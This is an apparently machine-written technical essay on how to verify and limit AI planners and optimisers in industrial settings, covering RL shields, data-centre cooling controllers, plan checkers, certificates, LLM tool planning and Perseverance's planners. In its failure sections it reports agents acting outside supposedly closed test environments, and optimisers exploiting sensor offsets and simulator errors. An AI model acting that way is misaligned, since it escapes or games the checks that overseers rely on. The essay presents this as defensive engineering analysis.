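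The planner may then choose any action that is sure to keep the next state in the safe set. If the tank starts at 80 m³ and fills at full inflow, it reaches 95 m³ after three hours. Another hour at full inflow would bring it to exactly 100 m³, after which an overflow would be unavoidable, so the only permitted inflow is now 8.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) limits when a controller may open or close the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The paper treats the problem as a game in which the environment picks the flows and the controller picks the valve setting, and searches for the states from which the controller can always win. The game has 602 states, and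 its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. From 93 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 99.

The controller's job is to save heating energy, but it isn't given a model of how energy use depends on the water level. The safety calculation doesn't need one either. It uses only a coarse model of the level and the valve, which makes the method practical for plants too complicated to model in full. However, the number of states grows quickly with each added variable, and five variables with 100 values each already give 10 billion states.

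### Masks and shields in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error from a numerical reward. An untrained program tries bad actions many times, which is acceptable in a computer game but not in a reactor. A shield is a separate component that stops unsafe actions from reaching the equipment. It can work as an action mask, which lets the program choose only from the actions that are safe in the current state. It can also alter an unsafe action after the program has chosen it, as run-time filters do.

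Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that to guarantee safety, the model behind the shield must cover everything relevant to safety, including the worst disturbances and the model's own errors. Like the pessimistic plan checker described earlier, the shield then errs only by rejecting safe actions. Without such a model, they say, provably safe methods don't apply. They tested masking and two ways of altering actions on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and all three kept the systems safe.

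Many developers instead subtract points from the reward when the program does something dangerous, and hope that it learns to stop. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) compared this penalty with a hard limit in four simulated tasks. The program steered a ball towards a moving target in two of them and a spaceship between walls in the other two. Crossing a boundary ended the attempt. Before training, the researchers recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task and fitted a simple model of how an action changes the distance to each boundary. During training, a "safety layer" used this model to check each action. If an action would bring the object too close to a boundary, the layer replaced it with the nearest acceptable one.

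With the safety layer, the program never crossed a boundary in any of the ten training runs for any of the four tasks. Dalal and colleagues also tested penalties, trying six widths for the penalty zone along the boundaries, but a significant share of attempts ended in a violation at every width. The layer also sped up learning, and in the spaceship tasks only the program with the layer learned to reach the target.

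This is good evidence that a limit works better than a penalty, but it doesn't prove that the layer is safe. Its model was fitted to data from random episodes that could end in a boundary crossing, and the count of zero excludes those episodes. The layer also checked only one step ahead. This was enough because the ball and the spaceship could turn away within a few steps, and Dalal and colleagues had left a margin for inertia. With the slow inlet valve, a one-step check would let the tank reach 100 m³ at full inflow, unless someone had set the limit at 96 m³.

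*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with cases in which a strict guarantee is hard to get. In one world, the program moves along a slippery cliff above lava, where even a sensible step can end badly. The software calculates the risk of every action in every state and masks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. In another world, an adversary hunts the program, and the shield is designed for the worst moves the adversary could make.

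*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) estimates the safe set from data, for a restricted class of systems. The method generates larger candidate sets as data come in, but the shield uses a larger set only after a separate calculation has certified it. In both papers the result is a probability, so anyone who buys a "shielded" controller should ask how large the remaining risk is. They should also ask how the shield was built, since the term covers both formal and empirical constructions, as the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows.

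### Google's data centres, 2016 to 2018

The best-documented industrial example is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment, and the data centre's managers decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40% of the energy used for cooling. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much work, and in August 2018 Google announced that the system controlled the cooling at several data centres directly.

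*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system picked the combination with the lowest predicted use that met its safety constraints. For each of the billions of possible actions, the system estimated its confidence that the action was good, and it discarded actions with low confidence.

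The chosen action then had to pass two checks. The AI system checked it against constraints that the data centre's operators had written. After the instruction arrived from the cloud, the data centre's own control system checked it against a separate set. The local check matters more for a verifier because it still works if the cloud software is wrong. The confidence estimate is useful but much weaker, since it comes from the planner and a network can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction.

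The operators could switch from AI control back to the older rules at any time. Gamble and Gao also list monitoring, automatic failover and other protections for the running system. In addition, Google limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

Google reported that the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. The difference between this 30% and the earlier 40% is weak evidence of how much the narrow range, imposed for safety, limited the improvement, because the two figures describe different systems and the 30% was still rising.

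### The trials of 2022

Four years later, Luo and colleagues reported on two trials with Trane, a company that makes building management systems. One took place at a university and the other in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They describe the core algorithm of their controller, BCOOLER, as similar to the one in Google's data centres. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, counts the two trials as reinforcement learning but wants better public evidence before saying the same of the data centres. This distinction doesn't affect the limits on the controller's actions, which don't depend on how it learned.

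BCOOLER had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. The software could guarantee the action constraints because it could check each setting before sending it. For example, if a chiller's setting must not exceed 42 °F, the software never sends a higher one. It could not guarantee the sensor constraints, because readings such as water temperature also depend on the weather and on how many people are in the building.

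Every five minutes the controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met all the action constraints. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and the constrained sensor readings for each one. BCOOLER kept a combination only if

μ + σ ≤ limit

for every constrained reading (with the signs reversed for lower limits), where *μ* is the average of the ten predictions and *σ* their standard deviation, a measure of how much the networks disagree. For example, with a limit of 45 °F, an average prediction of 44.5 passes if *σ* is 0.3 but fails if it is 0.7. From the remaining combinations BCOOLER usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again adjusted for disagreement. In 5% of its decisions it tried a promising but less certain one in order to learn. If nothing remained, Trane's existing rule-based controller took over. It also took over if BCOOLER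 violated a constraint by more than a set tolerance.

The predictions covered only the next 15 minutes, which was too short for deciding how many chillers to run. Under the two-hour rule, a chiller that had been switched off might be needed but unavailable long after the forecast ended. This is the same problem as with the tank, and Luo and colleagues solved it by using hand-written rules instead of the networks to make the decision.

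To measure the savings, they switched between BCOOLER and Trane's controller every day for about three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane's controller had been tuned beforehand, so the savings over an average plant might have been larger. BCOOLER met the sensor constraints most of the time, about as often as Trane's controller. The shopping centre's managers tolerated small violations that affected comfort, but even occasional violations of the reactor's 12-bar limit would be unacceptable.

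These results are several years old; the measurements at one site date from 2021. Data centres built for AI have since begun using learned controllers. Phaidra (2026), which sells such controllers, says in a press release that its agent sends temperature settings to liquid-cooling equipment in live facilities and cut temperature overshoots by 75 to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional controllers. A vendor's claims deserve some caution, and Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can expect. Google's figure from 2016 is still the industry's best-known benchmark.

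### What the limits cost

Luo and colleagues found that some of BCOOLER's constraints were too tight, though they did not measure how much more it would have saved with looser ones. Sometimes the constraints contradicted each other and left no permitted action. At other times, Trane's controller took an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. The two teams then worked out which constraints the plant needed and relaxed the others.

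Writing the list of limits was hard because nobody had done it before. A facility manager can easily tell whether something is wrong in a given situation, but finds it hard to name every possible problem in advance. A plant that wants to limit an optimiser should therefore expect to revise its first list, and should treat each relaxation of a limit as a safety decision. If an optimiser keeps running into a limit, that shows only that the limit costs money, and the limit may still be necessary.

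Engineers can estimate the cost of a limit beforehand by running a solver like the reactor's offline, with and without the limit, and comparing the cheapest schedules. If the limit adds 0.5% to the cost of a shift, it is hardly worth arguing about. If it adds 20%, a better model or a more accurate sensor may be worth buying, because either could justify a looser limit. A limit may even help while a program is still learning, as it did in the experiments with the ball and the spaceship.

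### How limits fail

The most obvious failure is that the planner acts through a channel nobody listed. Yudkowsky admits that a perfect player of noughts and crosses can be contained only if it can't, for instance, use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. This is far-fetched for a game program, but the circuit that Bird and Layzell evolved did become a radio receiver. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases of their agents acting outside test environments that people believed were closed.

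In a process plant, the missing channel will probably be more ordinary. For example, the reactor's optimiser might publish a forecast of its steam demand, which the boiler house uses to decide how many boilers to run. The forecast is then an actuator, even though it looks like a report. Engineers can find such channels by listing the systems that read each of the planner's outputs and the people who act on its messages.

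A limit can also fail because it exists only in the planner's own software. Researchers at Penn State built the operating ranges of cooling equipment into their controller's model, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *New AI Software Could Cut Data Center Cooling Costs By 25%*. This is a sensible way to plan, and they tested it only on a simulated data centre, but in a real one a faulty update could remove the ranges along with the rest of the model. A mix-up of units can also disable a limit. Luo and colleagues found sensors whose units differed from those in the constraints. If the maximum is 45 °F but the sensor reports in °C, water at 20 °C (68 °F) passes the check because 20 is less than 45. A separate limit in the chiller's own controller would still stop the planner from setting the water temperature that high.

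The planner can also do harm with permitted actions when the model used to set the limits is wrong. The shield for the hot-water tank is designed for an inflow of at most 2 litres a second. If a worn valve lets through 2.5, opening it when the tank holds 93 litres adds 7.5 litres in three seconds, and the tank overflows. The proof applies only to tanks that behave like the model. It also covers only the harms that someone wrote down, so without the three-second rule, the shield would let the controller open and close the valve every second until it wore out.

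Sensors cause a subtler version of this problem. In one of the buildings, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, where a limit of 45 °F applied. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the reading in the main pipe to exactly 45 °F. This was a clever way to save energy if the chiller's thermometer was reading high, but if the main pipe's thermometer was reading low, the water was 2 °F too warm even though it appeared to meet the limit. Because a good optimiser runs the system close to its limits, a safety limit needs a margin for sensor error and, where the stakes are high, an independent shutdown system with its own sensor.

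## Checking a finished plan before it is carried out

Limits on single actions don't prevent a planner from combining permitted actions in unsafe ways. If the planner returns a finite list of actions, a plan checker can simulate them in order on a model of the plant before any are carried out.

### Stepping through the plan

In classical planning, the simplest kind, a state is a set of true facts and every action has exactly one possible result. Each action *a* has preconditions, pre(*a*), which must be true beforehand. It also has a list of facts that it makes true, add(*a*), and a list of facts that it makes false, del(*a*). Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, give the standard rule for the next state:

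s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

In words, the checker takes the current facts, removes those in del(*a*) and adds those in add(*a*). The whole check runs as follows:

1. Load the start state and confirm that it satisfies the safety constraint.
2. Confirm that all the preconditions of the next action are true, and reject the plan if they are not.
3. Apply the rule to get the next state.
4. Confirm that the new state satisfies the safety constraint.
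5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list ends, then confirm that the goal is true.

The standard definition of a valid plan covers only the preconditions and the goal, so engineers have to add tests of the safety constraint themselves. In an invented start-up procedure for the reactor, the goal is an open feed valve, and the safety constraint is that the cooling pump runs whenever the valve is open. Without the added tests, a plan that opens the valve while the pump is off could pass as valid.

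| Action | Preconditions | Facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (Start state) | | Power on |
| Open the cooling valve | Power on | Power on, cooling valve open |
| Start the cooling pump | Power on, cooling valve open | Power on, cooling valve open, pump running |
| Open the feed valve | Pump running | Power on, cooling valve open, pump running, feed valve open |

This plan passes. Suppose the planner adds a fourth action, stopping the pump, because pumping costs money. The pump is running, so that action's precondition is true, and the feed valve is still open at the end, so the new plan reaches its goal. It fails only the test of the safety constraint after the fourth action.

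The result applies only to the start state that the checker loaded. If someone closes the cooling valve by hand after the check, the plan needs a new check, so the plant's control system should read the start state again just before execution.

Quantities such as pressure can also change during a step. A checker that tests the pressure only at the end of each ten-minute step would accept a schedule whose pressure peaks at 12.3 bar after four minutes and falls back to 11.8 by the tenth. If the pressure can't rise faster than 0.4 bar a minute, engineers can have the checker test it every 30 seconds and require at most 11.7 bar each time. The pressure can then rise by at most 0.2 bar before the next test, to 11.9 bar.

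### Why checking can be much cheaper than finding

Thirty true-or-false facts give 2³⁰ possible states, about a billion. If ten actions are available in every state, there are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences of 40 actions. A planner may have to search a large part of this space, but a checker follows only one sequence. It makes 40 checks for a 40-step plan, so its work grows only in proportion to the plan's length.

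Results in complexity theory indicate that finding a plan is inherently harder than checking one. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a classical planning problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This result describes the worst case, and planners still solve many large problems quickly by using shortcuts. A planner can use any shortcut, even one that is sometimes wrong, without changing how the verifier checks the finished plan.

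### When checking gets expensive

Some problems with short descriptions have only very long solutions. The rules for a 30-digit binary counter that can only count up by one fit on a page, but getting from all zeros to all ones takes 1,073,741,823 steps. A checker that steps through the plan does as much work as a search through every state. Engineers can avoid this by setting a maximum length for plans.

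Unknown facts in the start state also add work. If ten of the 30 facts are unknown, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible start states. Checking a 40-step plan from each of them takes 1,024 × 40 = 40,960 step checks, which is still trivial for a computer. With 20 unknown facts, it would take about 42 million step checks.

The checker can often avoid the enumeration by marking those facts as unknown and rejecting the plan if an action needs one of them. This takes only 40 step checks, but it may reject good plans when an action's effect depends on an unknown fact. Suppose one of two pumps is broken, nobody knows which, and a button starts whichever pump works. Enumerating both cases shows that one pump will be running, but a checker that marks both pumps as unknown can't establish this.

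A plan is harder to check when its actions have uncertain effects. If each of the 40 actions can turn out in two ways, there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible histories. Many of these lead to the same state, so the checker can list the possible states instead, but there may still be a billion of them.

For quantities such as pressure, a checker can calculate a range that is sure to contain the true value. The range tends to widen with every step. If each ten-minute step adds an uncertainty of ±0.1 bar, the forecast for the end of an eight-hour shift is uncertain by ±4.8 bar, and the checker will reject almost every schedule. Engineers can instead check shorter plans, or plans that include measurements and conditions.

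### Certificates for claims that a plan can't prove

Stepping through a valid plan shows that the goal is reachable in the model. A planner may also report that no plan exists or that its plan is optimal, but the plan checker can't confirm either claim. For such claims, programmers can use a certifying algorithm, which returns each answer with evidence that a much simpler program can check.

Suppose a plant has to divide its chemicals between two storerooms so that no two chemicals in the same room react. If this is possible, a certifying algorithm returns the two lists, and the checker looks for reacting pairs within each list. If it is impossible, the algorithm returns a ring with an odd number of chemicals, each of which reacts with the next. The simplest ring is three chemicals that all react with one another, because two of them would have to share a room. The checker only has to confirm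 the reactions in the ring, even if the plant stores thousands of chemicals.

A planner can prove that no plan exists by supplying, as a certificate, a set of states that no action leads out of and that includes the start state but no goal state. Suppose the goal is to open a reactor's feed valve, but a technician has locked the cooling pump's circuit breaker and none of the optimiser's actions can unlock it. The certificate is the set of all states in which the breaker is locked, the pump is off and the feed valve is closed. The pump can't start while the breaker is locked, and the valve can't open while the pump is off, so no action leads out of the set and no plan can open the valve. The checker compares each action with this short description instead of listing the states, although for some problems no short description exists.

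If engineers replace "goal state" with "unsafe state", the same certificate proves that no sequence of actions can break the safety constraint. The certificate is then an invariant, which a solver can search for. The original certificate, which proves that no sequence of actions reaches the goal, also matters for safety when a planner searches for a way out of an emergency and reports that there is none.

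To prove that no other plan has a lower cost, a planner can supply a lower bound, *h(x)*, on the remaining cost from every state *x*. The checker confirms that *h* is zero or less in every goal state, and that no action lowers *h* by more than the action's cost. Any plan from the start state *x₀* must then cost at least *h(x₀)*.

For example, suppose a tank is at 20 °C and must reach at least 80 °C. One action heats it by 20 degrees for €3 and another heats it by 10 degrees for €2. The planner supplies *h(T)* = 0.15 × (80 − *T*). The first action lowers *h* by 3 and the second by 1.5, so neither lowers it by more than its cost. *h* is 9 at 20 °C and must fall to 0 or below, so every plan costs at least €9. A plan that uses the first action three times costs €9, so no plan is cheaper.

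A safety engineer rarely needs proof that a schedule is the cheapest, because a schedule can be safe without being the cheapest. The proof is useful for working out how much a limit adds to the cost, which is done by running the solver with and without that limit and comparing the results. If the solver missed the cheapest schedule in either run, the difference would be misleading.

An error in the checker can make it accept an invalid plan. In 2018, Mohammad Abdulaziz and Peter Lammich wrote a validator for classical plans and proved it correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A user can therefore rely on the validator to accept only plans that are valid under a written definition of the planning language. The user still has to make sure the model describes the plant correctly.

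### Language models with an external checker

A language model's plan needs checking because it can look plausible and still not work. According to Shrestha and colleagues, earlier researchers have documented language models' limitations on formal planning problems and found that the models can fail to correct their own mistakes without outside feedback. One remedy is to have external critics check the model's proposals for errors. Another is to have the model translate the task into a formal planning problem and let a classical planner solve it. The resulting plan is valid for the formal problem, but the model may have translated the task incorrectly.

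Shrestha and colleagues built CGAP, a system that gives the language model less to translate. It is for software agents that answer requests by calling tools, such as a weather service. A conventional program reads the catalogue of tools and turns each tool into an action, whose preconditions are the tool's required inputs and whose effects are its outputs. The language model only has to list the results the user wants, and a classical planner works out the calls that would produce them.

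In one example, a user wants Monday's forecast for Paris and Nice, and Tuesday's for Nice only. The tools' results aren't available during planning, so the planner records only that some latitude is available, not which city it belongs to. It therefore plans one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. During execution, the language model proposes the missing lookups for Nice and Tuesday. Before each call, a conventional program confirms that the preconditions are true and that the remaining plan would still work. The language model must also identify a source for each input, such as the user's message or an earlier result, and the program copies or converts the value from that source, so the model can't make up inputs.

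The researchers tested CGAP on four sets of tasks with three fairly small language models. In all 15 comparisons, it scored higher than a plain agent, which calls tools until it replies, by about 5 to 29 points. On tasks in which a tool works only in certain conditions, such as a messaging tool that needs a mobile signal, the weakest model scored 98.4 with CGAP and 62.8 as a plain agent. Giving the plain agent written notes about the same conditions raised its score only to 79.6. This is good evidence for enforcing preconditions with a program rather than explaining them to the model, although it comes from one set of tasks and one model.

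The classical planner mattered less with a stronger language model. When the researchers replaced the planner with the language model but kept the checks, the weakest model lost up to 16.8 points. GPT-5 mini, the strongest of the three, lost at most 4.8, and only one of its five differences was statistically clear. Better models may therefore need less help finding plans. The checks are still useful because they guarantee that every call meets its preconditions, however good the model is.

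This guarantee doesn't ensure that a call uses the right values. The latitudes of Paris and Nice both count as "a latitude", so a request for the wrong city's forecast can pass every check before the call. A second language model then compares the result with the request, but it can make mistakes and can't undo a call that has already changed something, so this comparison would come too late for a valve command. Even with GPT-5 mini, CGAP completed only 73.7% of the tasks in a simulated shop, where agents cancel, change and return orders.

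CGAP can also report that no plan exists, after it has explored every reachable state. That result holds only for the tools as the catalogue describes them. A user has to trust the search or repeat it, so the report falls short of a certificate. CGAP could supply the set of explored states as a certificate, since the set contains no goal state and no action leads out of it.

### A certificate that a robot will stop in the right place

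*Planning to Stop* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) deals with continuous motion and uncertain effects. In its main test, a simulated rectangular robot, 90 cm long and 62 cm wide, must pass through a doorway, turn and stop within 5 cm of a target. The planner, GeoDiff, has 15 seconds to produce a motion program and a certificate. A separate verifier accepts the program only if the robot's whole body stays clear of obstacles, every permitted emergency stop is safe and the robot comes to rest inside the target area. These conditions must hold for every start position, measurement error and disturbance within stated bounds.

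The verifier tracks ranges, so it must keep them from growing needlessly wide. In a simplified example, a robot and a wall are 1 unit apart. An error of up to 0.3 shifts both positions together, and each position also has a separate error, up to 0.08 for the robot and 0.07 for the wall. The shared error doesn't change the distance between them, so the true gap is between 0.85 and 1.15. A checker that treated all the errors as independent would calculate a gap between 0.25 and 1.75, and would reject many safe programs.

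If a program fails only because the robot might stop outside the target area, GeoDiff shifts the last part of the route and submits the new program to the verifier. It also reuses geometric calculations that several candidate programs share. It certified 61 of 139 tasks with these two features and 44 without them. Given only five seconds, it certified 20.

The best conventional route planner found routes for 119 of the tasks, but only 13 led to certificates. Some of the other 106 may have been safe but failed because the researchers had to convert them into the kinds of motion that the verifier accepts. A rejection means only that the planner didn't supply a proof in time, so a plant or robot that relies on certificates needs a safe fallback for when it has none.

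The guarantee rests on six assumptions, including that the map covers all the space obstacles occupy for as long as the robot moves, and that the robot's steering, delays and braking stay within their stated bounds. The certificate includes a code calculated from the task, which prevents anyone from mistakenly using the certificate for a different map or target. Zheng and colleagues have not proved their verifier's program correct in the way that Abdulaziz and Lammich did for theirs.

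In simulated drives along the routes, the robot collided twice in 710 runs, both times on the same task with added disturbances. The robot's controller followed the line of the certified route but did not carry out the certified program, which also specifies how the robot moves along that line. The certificate therefore did not cover these runs. A conventional planning and control system collided 36 times in the same number of runs, so the routes may still have helped, although the two systems differed in other ways. An engineer who buys a certified planner should ask whether the certificate covers the controller that will carry out its plans.

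### The AI-planned drives on Mars

Nobody can steer a Mars rover live, because a radio signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to reach the planet (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). For 28 years, human drivers have planned routes in advance, usually with waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. Perseverance then uses its own navigation software to get around obstacles between waypoints.

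For the two drives in December 2025, engineers at JPL gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude looked for hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples in orbital images. Anthropic reports that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints. JPL's engineers then ran the commands through the digital twin, a simulation they use every day, to check the rover's projected positions and predict hazards.

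The rover drivers also reviewed the plans and made small changes. At one point the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Images from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. Perseverance then completed both drives, of 210 and 246 metres.

The planned route for the second drive has seven waypoints, and JPL describes the rover's actual track as matching it very closely. Claude was only partly responsible for this match. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* explains that the human drivers had set the first part of the drive from ground images, although JPL's announcement describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners". The rover's navigation software also chose its own path between the waypoints, as the animation in JPL's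 *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows.

JPL could not check those choices beforehand, but it could restrict the navigation software to routes inside "keep-in zones" marked on the map. The drives therefore combined a plan that people could check in advance with a policy whose actions they had restricted. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes another of the rover's systems, an onboard planner that makes scheduling decisions on the spot.

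The drives show that a language model can write a rover plan in the existing command format, and that JPL's existing simulation and reviewers can handle it. Two successful drives are very little evidence of reliability, because even a method that failed on three drives out of four would succeed twice in a row about 6% of the time. No one published a comparison with a human plan for the same terrain. The engineers estimate that Claude could halve route-planning time, but the estimate comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in it. Saving time by cutting the drivers' review would not be worthwhile, because that review caught the detail that Claude had missed.

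### How a checked plan still fails

If a fact is missing from the planner's information, as the sand ripples were, a checker whose model also lacks it will pass the plan. The Spirit rover got stuck in soft soil in 2009 and never moved again. A check based only on slope could not have detected the danger, because a slope map doesn't show how firm the soil is. Engineers can reduce the risk by giving the checker a source of information that the planner didn't have, as JPL's drivers did with the ground images.

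The checker may also lack a constraint. Suppose the reactor's checker tests that the pressure stays below 12 bar until the end of the shift. A schedule that ends at 11.4 bar with the pressure rising by 0.4 bar a minute would pass, even though the reactor in the earlier example could no longer avoid exceeding 12 bar from that state. The missing constraint is that the last state must lie in the safe set. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the robot to finish at rest.

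The facility managers who worked with Luo and colleagues found it hard to think of missing constraints in advance, but these are easier to notice in a particular plan. Operators should therefore read the accepted schedules for the first few months after a plant installs a new optimiser, and engineers should turn each justified objection into a written constraint.

A third problem is that the search can favour plans that exploit errors in the simulator. In the late 1990s Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to write programs that control how a cable brakes a landing aircraft. His simulator gave better scores for smaller forces on the aircraft and the pilot. Some of the programs produced forces so large that the computer could not store the numbers correctly and recorded them as zero. These programs received perfect scores but would have been dangerous on a real runway. Testing them again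 in the same simulator would have given the same scores.

Ordinary tests of a simulator can easily miss such errors. Suppose the reactor's simulator underestimates the heat of the reaction in ten of a thousand possible schedules. An engineer who compares the simulator with the plant on 20 random schedules will probably miss all ten and conclude that the simulator is accurate. But an optimiser that compares all thousand may well choose one of the ten, because they seem to need less cooling than they really do and so look cheaper to run.

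A second model can catch these schedules if it doesn't share the error. For the reactor, this might be a simple heat balance that a different team has written from different measurements. Two simulators that use the same wrong reaction data will make the same mistake, however different their software is. The second model also has to be kept out of the optimiser's search. If the optimiser can keep submitting schedules until one passes both models, each retry is another chance to find one that passes only because of errors in both.

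Margins help when the errors are small. If the simulator has underestimated the peak pressure by as much as 0.3 bar, the checker should reject any schedule that reaches 11.7 bar in the simulation. Engineers should base the margin on schedules that the optimiser chose, because the error on ordinary schedules may be much smaller. No reasonable margin would have helped with Feldt's simulator, which reported an enormous force as zero.

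Engineers can also compare the simulator's predictions with telemetry, the measurements that arrive during execution. If the schedule should have brought the reactor to 11.2 bar after 20 minutes but the sensor reads 11.5, the simulator is wrong about something, and operators can abandon the schedule while the plant still has enough cooling. Engineers can then track these errors over many shifts. If the errors average zero for schedules written by operators, but the real pressure is usually higher than predicted for schedules written by the optimiser, the optimiser is probably choosing schedules because the simulator is wrong about them. Engineers should then correct the simulator before using it to approve more schedules.

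## Testing the planner when its plans cannot be checked one by one

Some planners act before anyone can check their plans. The Perseverance rover's onboard planner revises its schedule about 16 times a day, and the rover is too far from Earth for engineers to approve each change first. ACAS Xu can change its advice every second. Engineers therefore have to verify such planners before using them, and much of the evidence comes from tests.

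### Perseverance's onboard planner

The onboard planner took control of Perseverance's daily schedule on 5 October 2023. It decides when the rover wakes up, warms its motors and instruments, drives, takes pictures and goes back to sleep. It doesn't choose the rover's routes, which Claude did for the two drives in December 2025. Before October 2023, operators fixed the times of these activities in advance and allowed generous margins. Parjan and Gaines's *In OBP We Trust* cites a study which found that activities on an earlier rover, Curiosity, took on average 28% less time than planned.

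Operators now send a list of activities, each with a priority, permitted start times and conditions, such as that certain pictures must be taken after the drive. The planner turns this list into a schedule, and a second program carries it out and can start an activity a little earlier or later than planned. If an activity fails, or ends much earlier or later than expected, the planner makes a new schedule.

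The planner's search is very restricted. It takes the activities in order of priority, gives each one a time that satisfies the constraints, and never moves it again while making that schedule. Suppose a two-hour drive may start any time from 12:00 to 14:00, and the rover must stand still at 13:00 for a lower-priority photograph. If the planner puts the drive at 12:00, it has to leave out the photograph. A planner that could backtrack (change earlier choices) would move the drive to 14:00 and fit in both.

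JPL chose this method mainly because the rover's computer is slow and the planner has to finish within about a minute. But the restriction also makes the planner easier to predict. The engineers could show that it always finishes, because the size of the input limits the work in every part of the algorithm. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) explains that the engineers replaced one numerical search with a table of heating times, which guaranteed that this part would finish too. They also rejected a feature that would have used the rover's time better, because the gain didn't justify the extra software and testing.

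The restricted search also makes it easier to explain why an activity is missing from a schedule. An activity's place depends only on those the planner placed before it, so changing an activity can't move any that were placed earlier. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes a tool called Crosscheck that uses this property. If the 64th activity doesn't fit, Crosscheck tries to schedule it after only the first 32. If it fits there, the obstacle comes later in the list; otherwise, it is among those 32. By halving the list each time, Crosscheck finds the step that caused the problem in about six runs. It then looks for the smallest group of constraints that can't all hold at once.

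The planner is predictable only when its inputs are known. A drive that ends late, a cold motor or a low battery can change the schedule for the rest of the day, and each new schedule creates further possibilities, so nobody could test them all.

### Testing with past days on Mars

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports that the test campaign began in October 2021, eight months after the rover landed. The engineers divided the planner's job into capabilities, such as managing the battery, heating the motors and obeying the conditions between activities, and wrote tests for each. Most tests used a simulator that ran the real flight software several times faster than real time. Others used a copy of the rover's computer or a nearly identical rover on Earth.

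In one test, activity C could start only if A had succeeded and B had finished. An engineer sent a command that made A fail. The planner correctly dropped C but still ran the next two activities, because their conditions let them start even if an earlier activity was missing. The test copied the way the rover's drive team intended to write its plans, which was meant to keep one failure from cancelling the rest of the day.

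The engineers also took plans that Perseverance had carried out between its 100th and 600th Martian days and converted them for the new planner. Because they had these plans, they dropped formal Monte Carlo testing, which runs many simulations under randomly chosen conditions. Real plans contain combinations of activities that a random generator might never produce. However, 500 Martian days is only about three-quarters of a Martian year, so real conditions alone would have left some seasons untested. For the heating tests, the engineers fed artificial temperatures into the simulator.

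Testing of the first release uncovered 57 anomalies. Several critical ones concerned heating, which is complicated because motors must be warm before they move and the heating sometimes has to run while the main computer is asleep. JPL resolved some anomalies by changing the software and others by giving operators a new rule to follow. By February 2025, there had been 59 problem reports from testing and six anomalies in flight. Testing had therefore caught about nine-tenths of the known problems, but there may be others that haven't appeared yet.

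After the tests on Earth, JPL tried the planner on Mars three times between May and July 2023. When regular use began, JPL's engineers were still learning how the planner behaved, and software on the ground added constraints to every plan to limit how far activities could shift and how many could run at once.

Operators also simulate each plan before they send it. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes a ground simulator that contains parts of the real flight software and starts from the rover's latest telemetry. It makes a schedule, simulates its execution and reschedules when necessary. But it has to use predicted temperatures and a predicted battery charge, and its activities may take more or less time than the real ones. A single simulation therefore shows only one way the day could go, so an operator who wants to know whether a late drive would push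 a photograph out of the schedule has to simulate that case.

Chien (2026), in a later talk also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that the planner had carried out over 400 plans on over 700 Martian days by December 2025. In that time, the rover executed over 12,000 activities and drove more than 20 kilometres. As of September 2025, JPL had gone back to fixed schedules only for solar conjunction, when the Sun disrupts radio contact with Mars.

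### How ACAS X chooses its advice

The US Federal Aviation Administration is developing ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems. The version for large aircraft gives pilots vertical advice, such as to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more. Like ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, it chooses its advice from a table that designers computed by optimisation.

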